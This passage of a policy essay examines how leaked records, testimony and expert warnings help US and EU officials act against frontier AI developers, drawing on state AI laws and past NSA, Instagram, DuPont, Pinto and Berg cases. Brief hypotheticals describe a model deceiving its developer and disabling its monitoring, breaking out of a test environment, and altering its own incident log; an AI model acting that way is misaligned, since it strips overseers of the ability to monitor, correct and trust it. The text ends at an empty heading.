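Stories can have a much larger effect on the public. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Participants' belief that government responds to citizens rose by only 0.07 standard deviations when they were given facts about a major American climate law, but by 0.5 when they were shown a short film that told a fictional story of climate campaigners behind the law. The film also raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. Because the story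 was invented, its effect did not depend on how much it proved. A widely read resignation letter could also influence officials indirectly, by moving voters to write to them.

*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of American government officials with those of the public, and found that the officials were better informed but just as divided along party lines. Studies of the public are therefore probably a better guide to officials' partisan bias than to how much officials learn from a simple story.

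Researchers could readily adapt the design of *What policymakers want* (2026) to test AI disclosures directly. In that study, participants compare two programmes at a time and say which, if either, they would recommend. The descriptions vary the sample size, the cost and the type of evidence, from a focus group to a randomised experiment, so that the researchers can isolate the effect of each. For an AI version, researchers could show legislative staff the same danger as an expert's probability, a former employee's account or an authenticated log, and then ask whether they would request a briefing, open an inquiry or back a bill. They would also need to ask the staff beforehand about their views on AI regulation, since the Danish results suggest that the average response could hide opposite reactions to the same log.

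## What officials can do with a document that they cannot do with a warning

A legislator can vote for a bill because they believe a warning, but an attorney general who believes the same warning still needs admissible evidence of illegal conduct to win in court. A document helps a great deal in meeting the rules of evidence, but the conduct it describes must also be illegal, and until 2026 hardly any American law dealt specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

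### Opening an inquiry and asking for records

A resignation letter is usually enough to open an inquiry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency can investigate because it suspects a violation, or even just to make sure there isn't one. The agency can then issue a *subpoena*, a legal order to hand over records or testify. Courts generally enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too vague and the records are reasonably relevant. State attorneys general have broadly similar powers. A regulator therefore probably doesn't legally need a leaked document before looking into a company.

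Many legislators cannot subpoena documents on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui about the break-in at Hugging Face that July. It described the automated shutdown system it was building but did not send the logs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Casar and Matsui could not issue a committee subpoena on their own because their party, the Democrats, was then in the minority in the House.

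Documents matter more when an official drafts a demand for records. An official who has read only a letter warning of human extinction might ask for "all documents concerning catastrophic risk", which could cover most of what a safety team writes. The company can object that this is too vague and negotiate for months. With a leaked memo, the official can ask for the results of a named test and the messages in which managers discussed it. A former employee could supply the same details from memory, but an extinction estimate doesn't identify any particular record.

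Three state laws make drafting easier, because they require companies to create records that officials know about. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

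The laws' main duties fall on *large frontier developers*, meaning frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

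The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and gives enforcement powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after grounds for a reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
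| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Express power to take a dangerous model off the market | No | No | No | Yes |

According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. Those descriptions give an investigator a rough list of what to subpoena. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and must report any material deviation from the law's requirements. But the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, and might need a subpoena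 for the rest.

### Getting evidence into court

A court will consider a document only if somebody *authenticates* it, which means showing that it is what it appears to be. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, an official needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is genuine. For a company memo, an employee who recognises it can testify to that, or a technician can certify that the copy matches the original file. A copy from an anonymous leaker is harder to authenticate because there may be nobody to vouch for it. The official can instead subpoena the original from the company, which can hardly deny that a memo it handed over is genuine.

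Hearsay rules treat memos and warnings differently. A party to a case generally can't use a statement made outside court to prove that its contents are true, because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the person who made it. But the federal rules make an exception for what a company's employees say about their work while employed there. An official can therefore use an engineer's memo saying that a test was unsafe as evidence against the company. If the engineer resigns and publishes the same sentence a day later, the company can object that it is hearsay, and the engineer will probably have to testify in person.

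Most courts don't treat the automatically generated entries in an incident log as hearsay, because software wrote them. The official instead has to show that the system records events accurately. That could be difficult if the AI model under investigation was able to alter the log.

### Witnesses to facts and forecasters

Testimony is also evidence, and a witness without documents can win a case. A witness to facts must have personal knowledge of them. For example, a former employee could testify that she saw a model fail a safety test and that her manager told her to leave the failure out of a report. The company's lawyers can cross-examine her, and an official can look for the test in the company's records.

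A person who forecasts danger in court has to qualify as an expert. Under the federal rules, the side that calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. Nobody can give an error rate for estimates of human extinction, so a judge could well exclude a 20% estimate even from a leading researcher. A judge would be more likely to admit a narrower forecast, such as testimony that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, supported by experiments in which novices used similar models for harmless laboratory work.

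These restrictions apply to trials. A legislative committee can hear any witness it likes, and a regulator has more freedom when writing a general rule than when accusing a company. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An extinction estimate that a trial judge would exclude could therefore help justify a regulation, if a legislature had given some agency the power to write one.

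### Proving what a company knew

Many legal claims depend on what a company knew at the time. Fraud generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In many states, a jury can award punitive damages only if the company consciously disregarded a danger. A memo written before the event can directly prove what the company knew. A resignation letter written afterward shows what its author believed, but not what the managers had read.

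A warning can become evidence of knowledge if someone sends it inside the company early enough. Suppose a researcher emails her managers in March that a test environment is insecure, and a model breaks out of it in July. An attorney general can use the email to prove that the managers received the warning. The email isn't hearsay when used this way, because it shows that they were told whether or not it was correct. An email saying only that AI might kill everyone would be much less useful, since it wouldn't have alerted them to the insecure test environment.

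Who received the warning also matters. American courts disagree about whether they can combine what different employees knew to establish what a company knew, so a memo that reached an executive is stronger evidence than one that stayed in an engineer's folder.

The deadline for reporting an incident also depends on when the company learned of it. Suppose a log shows on a Monday that a model deceived its developer and disabled its monitoring, in a way that meets the narrow legal definition of a critical safety incident. Engineers discuss the log in messages on Tuesday, but the company's lawyers don't classify the event as a reportable incident until the following Monday. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the company has 72 hours to report from when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The engineers' messages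 could therefore show that the report was due by Friday. In California, the company has 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and it could argue that it discovered nothing until its lawyers reached their conclusion.

### Proving that a public statement was false

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The bans don't cover a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

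Suppose a company announces that it finished its safety tests before releasing a model, but a log dates the last test two weeks after the release. The log proves that the announcement was false. If the company calls this an honest mistake, an email could show that whoever wrote the announcement knew the real date. A tester who remembers the dates could also testify. A letter calling the company reckless would not help officials show that the announcement was false or made in bad faith, unless the letter's writer could say what had happened and when.

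An opinion is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about securities filings, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. If courts read the AI laws the same way, a company could say "we believe the risk is low" with little legal risk unless its records showed that it didn't believe this or had ignored contrary results.

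A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, but large developers still have to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

The duty to follow the published framework is probably more useful to an official with a leaked document than the ban on false statements. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before each release and an internal record shows that staff skipped it, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can make vague promises, or weaken a promise and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

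The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large frontier developer, though an attorney general could allege several violations. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and required that some kinds of incident actually cause harm before they are reportable. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the penalties in Illinois, and the same is true of SB 53.

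### Ordering a model off the market

None of the three state laws expressly lets an official halt a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

An attorney general who wants a halt would have to seek an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something, probably under more general law. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. An estimated 5% risk of extinction fits that test badly, although it is reasonable to argue as a matter of policy that a 5% chance of losing everyone is far worse than a certain but modest injury. Courts are often more willing to grant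 an injunction when a government proves that a company is breaking a statute, which again favours an official who has records of a violation.

The European Commission can order a halt to sales without first going to court. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its demand, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code.

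*Article 93* of the AI Act then allows the European Commission to request safety measures if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses either request faces the fines in the table. The clause on safety measures is the only one that requires serious concern, so on a literal reading the Commission could seek a recall without an evaluation. It would still need good evidence. A recital of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives companies the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond.

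Expert warnings also have a formal role in Europe. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk", and the alert can lead to an evaluation. A researcher who resigns could try to persuade the panel, though an extinction estimate alone would hardly make a risk concrete. The Commission's power to recall a model applies only within the EU and doesn't cover training elsewhere.

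The US government has restricted releases through export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials seem to have acted on their own view of what the models could do, without needing a leaked memo or a resignation.

### When no rule forbids the conduct

Suppose an authentic memo shows that a developer's executives thought their next model had a 10% chance of escaping human control and decided to release it anyway. None of the three state laws sets a maximum level of risk. If the company's framework allowed the release, and the company followed the framework and described the risk honestly in its published summaries, the attorney general could not allege a violation of those laws. The memo could still cause a scandal, and a legislator could quote it in support of a bill.

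New York nearly had a rule that would have covered this case. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, the memo would have been close to an admission of a violation. The 2026 amendment replaced that version with one closer to California's law. General laws on negligence and unfair business practices might still cover some of the same conduct, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how much they cover.

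Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a bad test result would allow officials to do:

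- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. The original July version had Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills.
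- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a company with an alarming test result might never get permission.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials would then see test results without waiting for a leak, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

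The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, so it would cover development as well as release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.

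## Past cases in which documents did and did not change regulation

The state AI laws are too new to show what officials will do with the records they require, but other fields have longer histories. The most useful cases are those in which someone warned of a danger without documents and someone later gave much the same warning with them, because the danger and many of the officials stayed the same. Three American disputes roughly fit this description: the government's collection of telephone records, Instagram's effect on teenagers, and a toxic chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. The Ford Pinto case and a 1974 letter from molecular biologists fit poorly with the idea that documents are what moves officials.

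### Telephone records

William Binney left the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, in October 2001 after more than thirty years. He had helped build ThinThread, a surveillance system that the agency dropped in favour of a much more expensive one called Trailblazer. In 2002, Binney and several colleagues complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). The inspector general reported major concerns about Trailblazer in 2004, and the NSA later abandoned it. A former congressional adviser writes in Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation* that ThinThread's developers also approached both official inquiries into the September 11 attacks and both congressional intelligence committees, but none followed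 up.

This was probably not the same warning that Edward Snowden gave in 2013. Thomas Drake, one of the group, told Type Investigations (2013) that the complaint was mainly about wasted money, not warrantless surveillance. By contrast, Reason's *Nick Gillespie Interviews William Binney, the Original NSA Whistleblower* describes the group as also alleging broad violations of privacy. Binney did make that allegation in later interviews, but he had no documents to show.

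USA Today came closer to Snowden's disclosure in May 2006, when it reported, relying on unnamed sources, that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from three telephone companies. Two of the companies denied it, and USA Today later conceded that it couldn't confirm that they had taken part. A federal judge in Chicago then dismissed a lawsuit against the third company, AT&T. The government had neither confirmed nor denied the collection, so the customers who sued had no way to prove that AT&T had handed over their records.

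Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after September 11. The interpretation was classified, so he couldn't reveal it and other people had to take his word for it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not do so wittingly.

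Two weeks earlier, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had lost a case for lack of the same kind of proof. They were challenging section 702, a different power that lets the NSA target foreigners abroad, because they thought the NSA was probably using it to intercept their calls with foreign contacts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked *standing*, which requires a person who sues to have suffered a real injury or be about to. A threatened injury has to be "certainly impending", and these plaintiffs could offer only a chain of guesses about whom the government would target. Some had spent money to avoid surveillance, such as by travelling to meet people in person, but the majority ruled that this did not give them standing because they had spent it out of their own fear.

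Fourteen weeks after that ruling, on 5 June 2013, the Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued six days later. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ACLU had standing because it "need not speculate" about whether the government had collected its records. The court also ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act, the government's legal basis for the programme, did not authorise it. The judges wrote that Americans first learned of the programme in June 2013, which suggests that USA Today's unnamed sources had established little seven years earlier.

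The leaked order named only Verizon Business Network Services, so it did not prove that the programme covered customers of other companies. Another group of plaintiffs, who were customers of Verizon Wireless, won a ruling against the programme in December 2013 but lost it on appeal in 2015 for this reason.

Outside the courts, President Obama announced limits on the programme in January 2014, seven months after the leak. Analysts could search only two steps out from a suspect's phone number instead of three, and a judge had to approve each number first. The House passed a weakened reform bill in May 2014, but the Senate's stronger version got only 58 of the 60 votes it needed in November 2014. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, nearly two years after the leak, and the NSA stopped collecting the records in bulk in November 2015.

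The leak was only one cause of the new law. Another was that section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Senators who liked the programme could protect it in November 2014 by blocking the bill, but by the following May, blocking all legislation on it would have meant losing section 215 altogether. The appeals court's ruling came during that debate, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* points out, so supporters also had to defend a programme that judges had just found unlawful. Without the expiry date, the bill might well have failed a second time. Snowden's documents also described surveillance under section 702, which Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024.

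This case is also a poor guide to whether documents change officials' minds, because many of the officials already knew about the programme. By 2015, judges on a secret surveillance court had renewed it 41 times, and the intelligence committees received regular reports on it. The leak mainly allowed outsiders to sue and critics such as Wyden to argue in public. Officials who deal with AI companies, by contrast, often haven't seen the records.

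### Instagram and teenagers

People had accused Facebook of harming children for years before anyone made its internal research public. In 2017 Sean Parker, the company's first president, publicly wondered what Facebook was doing to children's brains. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, asking him to drop plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. They cited published studies on social media and mental health, but the company continued with its plans.

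In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on tens of thousands of pages that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving the company. One internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Six months before the stories began, Mark Zuckerberg had told a congressional hearing that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health.

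The research was fairly weak. Facebook's staff had asked teenagers how they thought Instagram affected them, which can't establish its actual effects. The "one in three" figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The company replied that some of the findings came from as few as 40 people, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These were reasonable objections to the claim that Instagram harms teenagers, but they were much less useful against a claim of deception, which depended mainly on what Facebook's managers had heard from their own researchers.

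Facebook paused the children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first story, after ignoring the attorneys general for four months. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, and in November a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the investigation as following the newspaper reports about what the company knew. The states then used their own powers to obtain internal records. In October 2023 a large group of them sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in federal court, and nine other attorneys general sued separately.

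The federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and lasted just over a week. On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies agree to similar protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). That same day, the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal case, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported.

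The minimum payment is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The product changes are probably more significant. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a default block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Although the settlement came from a lawsuit, it does much of what a regulation would do, but only for Meta.

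Internal research was central to the states' argument. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general for Washington, D.C., said that Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. Witnesses mattered too. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in the first week that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety, and Meta settled before Zuckerberg had to take the stand. The company had also warned in a court filing that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Nobody outside Meta knows which of these worried it most.

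Congress, meanwhile, passed no law. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months after her testimony. It would have given platforms a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. In June 2026 the House passed its own version, without the duty of care, by 267 to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). In August, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, a Senate committee unanimously approved a version that kept the duty, and Blackburn called the House bill "toothless". On 1 October, almost five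 years after Haugen testified, advocates were still asking for a vote, according to Hagen (2026) in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*.

More documents from Meta would probably not have ended this deadlock. House leaders objected that a duty of care would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and slides about teenage girls are not evidence against that. The House did remove a clause that would have overridden state laws on children's safety online, and The Record credits a pivotal role in those negotiations to people without documents, parents whose children had died. One of them, Maurine Molak, had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times.

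### DuPont's PFOA records

Wilbur Tennant, a farmer near Parkersburg, West Virginia, spent much of the 1990s trying to get somebody to explain why his cattle were dying. The creek they drank from ran past a DuPont landfill. He filmed the foaming water, dissected dead cows on camera, and complained to state and federal officials. DuPont and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each appointed three veterinarians to study the herd. The veterinarians blamed Tennant for poor feeding and care.

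In 1999 Tennant sued DuPont, represented by Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had until then mostly defended chemical companies. A court ordered DuPont to hand over its files, and Bilott read about 110,000 pages. He found that DuPont had dumped waste containing PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon and one little known outside the industry. In March 2001 he sent EPA and other agencies a 972-page submission with the key court-ordered records attached.

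Some of the documents were twenty years old. In 1981, after learning of a study in which PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats, DuPont checked seven babies of women who worked with the chemical and found eye defects in two. In 1984, company scientists also found PFOA in a nearby public water supply. DuPont did not tell EPA or the people who drank the water.

West Virginia ordered an assessment of PFOA in November 2001, and EPA began a priority review the following year. EPA filed formal complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004, alleging four violations in total. EPA's *2004 Complaints and 2005 Prehearing Exchange for E.I. DuPont de Nemours* records that the final settlement covered four more, which involved further information about PFOA that EPA had obtained. Bilott's submission had therefore led EPA to evidence beyond what he sent.

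DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. But the journalist Nathaniel Rich later reported in the New York Times Magazine that the total was less than 2% of what DuPont earned from PFOA that year. The company admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

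EPA penalised DuPont for failing to report what it knew about PFOA, not for making people ill. No federal rule limited PFOA at the time, and EPA would have struggled to prove that the chemical caused disease. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to tell EPA promptly when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* describes the complaint as focusing on what DuPont had failed to report since 1981. The internal records were almost enough on their own to prove a violation, since they showed what DuPont knew and when. The incident reporting rules in the new state AI laws could work in the same way, although they cover a much narrower range of events.

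Six weeks after the settlement, EPA invited DuPont and seven other companies to cut PFOA emissions by 95% by 2010 and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight agreed, so EPA did not have to order the cuts. The records were not the only cause. 3M, which had supplied DuPont's PFOA, had found a related compound in the blood of people across the country, and in 2000, a year before Bilott wrote to EPA, it announced that it would stop making PFOA.

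Stronger evidence that PFOA harmed people came later, through a class action that residents had brought in 2001. DuPont settled it in 2004 on terms that paid for a health study of about 69,000 people, and by 2012 an independent panel of scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Bilott's documents contained no evidence of harm nearly as strong, but they had made the lawsuit possible. EPA did not set a national limit on PFOA in drinking water until 2024.

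### How quickly officials acted

In all three disputes, officials opened inquiries fairly soon after the documents came out and took far longer to make binding rules.

| Time from the documents to | Telephone records (June 2013) | Instagram (September 2021) | PFOA (March 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal inquiry | 2 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| First lawsuit or complaint by officials | None (the ACLU sued after 6 days) | 25 months | 40 months |
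| Binding national rule | 24 months | None by October 2026 | 23 years |

Both quick inquiries followed front-page news, whereas Bilott sent his records by post to agencies that receive a lot of post. The fastest rule came when Congress faced a deadline. Officials did not order a company to stop selling a product in any of these disputes, although the USA FREEDOM Act ended the government's own programme. A halt to the training of AI models would be a stronger measure than any that these documents led officials to impose on a company.

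### The Ford Pinto memo

In the best-known story about a damning corporate document, Ford worked out that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The document exists. Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote it in 1973 and estimated the costs and benefits of a design change that would reduce fires:

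- The benefits were 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, or about $49.5 million.
- The cost was $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.

For *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz examined the original document and found that Ford had prepared the analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and sent it to the agency. NHTSA was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The analysis covered cars and light trucks from every American manufacturer, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The figure of $200,000 for a life came from NHTSA's own estimate.

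For four years hardly anyone outside the regulator, NHTSA, paid attention to the analysis. In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto after hearing of several deaths, and NHTSA decided there was too little evidence. In August 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published an article by Mark Dowie that presented the analysis as Ford's reasoning about the Pinto and put the number of deaths at 500 or more. NHTSA opened an investigation almost at once. It counted 27 deaths and in May 1978 made an initial finding that the car was defective. Ford recalled 1.5 million vehicles the next month.

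The consumer group's request failed in 1974, while a recall came within ten months of the magazine's story, so a simple before-and-after comparison counts this as a success for documents. But the best-remembered document didn't prove what most people thought it did, and the regulator already had a copy. Dowie's story about it seems to have had more influence than the document's contents. Dowie also had better evidence, including Ford's own crash tests, in which fuel tanks ruptured at moderate speeds. A California appeals court relied on the crash tests and on testimony about what Ford's managers knew when it upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a badly burned boy in 1981.

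Schwartz also argued that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, though somewhat worse in fires after rear collisions. If he was right, the misreading helped make the public angrier than the facts justified. An AI company's staff might likewise write a rough estimate of how many people a release could kill, perhaps because a regulator asked for one. A leaker could present that page as proof that the company had decided the deaths were worth it, and an official who saw nothing else would have trouble telling whether it had.

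### The Berg letter

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other molecular biologists published a one-page letter in the journal *Science*. Researchers had just learned how to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from viruses that cause tumours or infect animals. No incident or leaked record had prompted the letter, and its signers acknowledged that their worry was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

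As far as anyone knows, all researchers worldwide complied with the pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, set up an advisory committee within three months, as the letter had requested. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. NIH made its version of those precautions a condition of funding in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Snowden's documents led to a statute after 24 months.

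The letter was effective partly because of who signed it. Several of the signers did this kind of work, and Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey virus after a colleague objected. They were giving up research in a field where rivals could overtake them, which made their concern more credible. Most of the people they wanted to persuade were colleagues who could judge the science for themselves. Officials could see that the experts requesting a pause stood to lose the most from it.

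The request was also easy to meet. It covered particular experiments, so scientists could tell whether they were complying, and most research in the field could continue. Few companies had money at stake in 1974. NIH could impose rules on its grant holders without going to Congress, though those rules didn't bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject over the next few years, but none passed.

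These conditions mostly don't hold for AI. A researcher who resigns from a frontier developer and calls for a halt is asking her former employer and its rivals to stop, at a cost of billions of dollars, and no agency funds their work on terms it could change. Still, the Berg letter is a counterexample to the claim that officials never act on expressed concern alone. It also shows that officials can respond quickly to a sincere, expert warning that later turns out to be exaggerated. Experiments over the next few years suggested that the risks were much smaller than the signers had feared, NIH relaxed its rules, and James Watson came to regret signing the letter.

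### What the cases have in common

In every successful case, officials or litigants could act under existing law. EPA enforced a reporting duty enacted in 1976, and the attorneys general relied mainly on consumer protection and children's privacy laws that predated Instagram. NHTSA could force a recall, and NIH could change the terms of its grants. The ACLU sued under a general law that lets people challenge unlawful acts by federal agencies. Where officials needed a new statute, they waited for years or are still waiting. Tobacco companies' internal documents became public in 1994, but Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009.

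However, the power to regulate wasn't enough by itself. EPA had been able to set limits on chemicals in drinking water since 1974, but it took 23 years after Bilott's submission to set one for PFOA. A limit requires an estimate of how much of a chemical is dangerous, and the memos couldn't provide that estimate.

Most of the cases also had a victim whom officials could identify. Tennant had lost cattle, and a thirteen-year-old passenger in a Pinto had burns over most of his body. In the surveillance case the injury was slight, but the ACLU could show that the government had collected its call records, whereas the plaintiffs in the Amnesty case couldn't show that their communications had been intercepted. Anyone who warns of human extinction has a much harder task, because the harm would come later and affect everyone, so officials have no particular victim to identify.

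Proof of concealment helped because it let officials punish dishonesty without settling a scientific question. EPA didn't need to show that PFOA causes cancer, and the states could argue that Meta had misled parents even if psychologists still disagreed about social media. The Verizon order showed that Clapper's answer to Wyden was false, and he apologised, though prosecutors never charged him. Several AI developers now publish their own alarming results, which makes it much harder to pursue them for concealment. This may be good for safety and still leave officials with less to use against them.

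The three main cases had all of these features, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The analysis in the Pinto case concealed nothing from the regulator, and the Berg letter involved no victim or secret, yet officials acted on both warnings with powers they already had. The Kids Online Safety Act has stalled, although there were victims and evidence of concealment. These exceptions suggest that existing powers matter most, but a handful of cases is weak evidence.

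### Why famous cases favour documents

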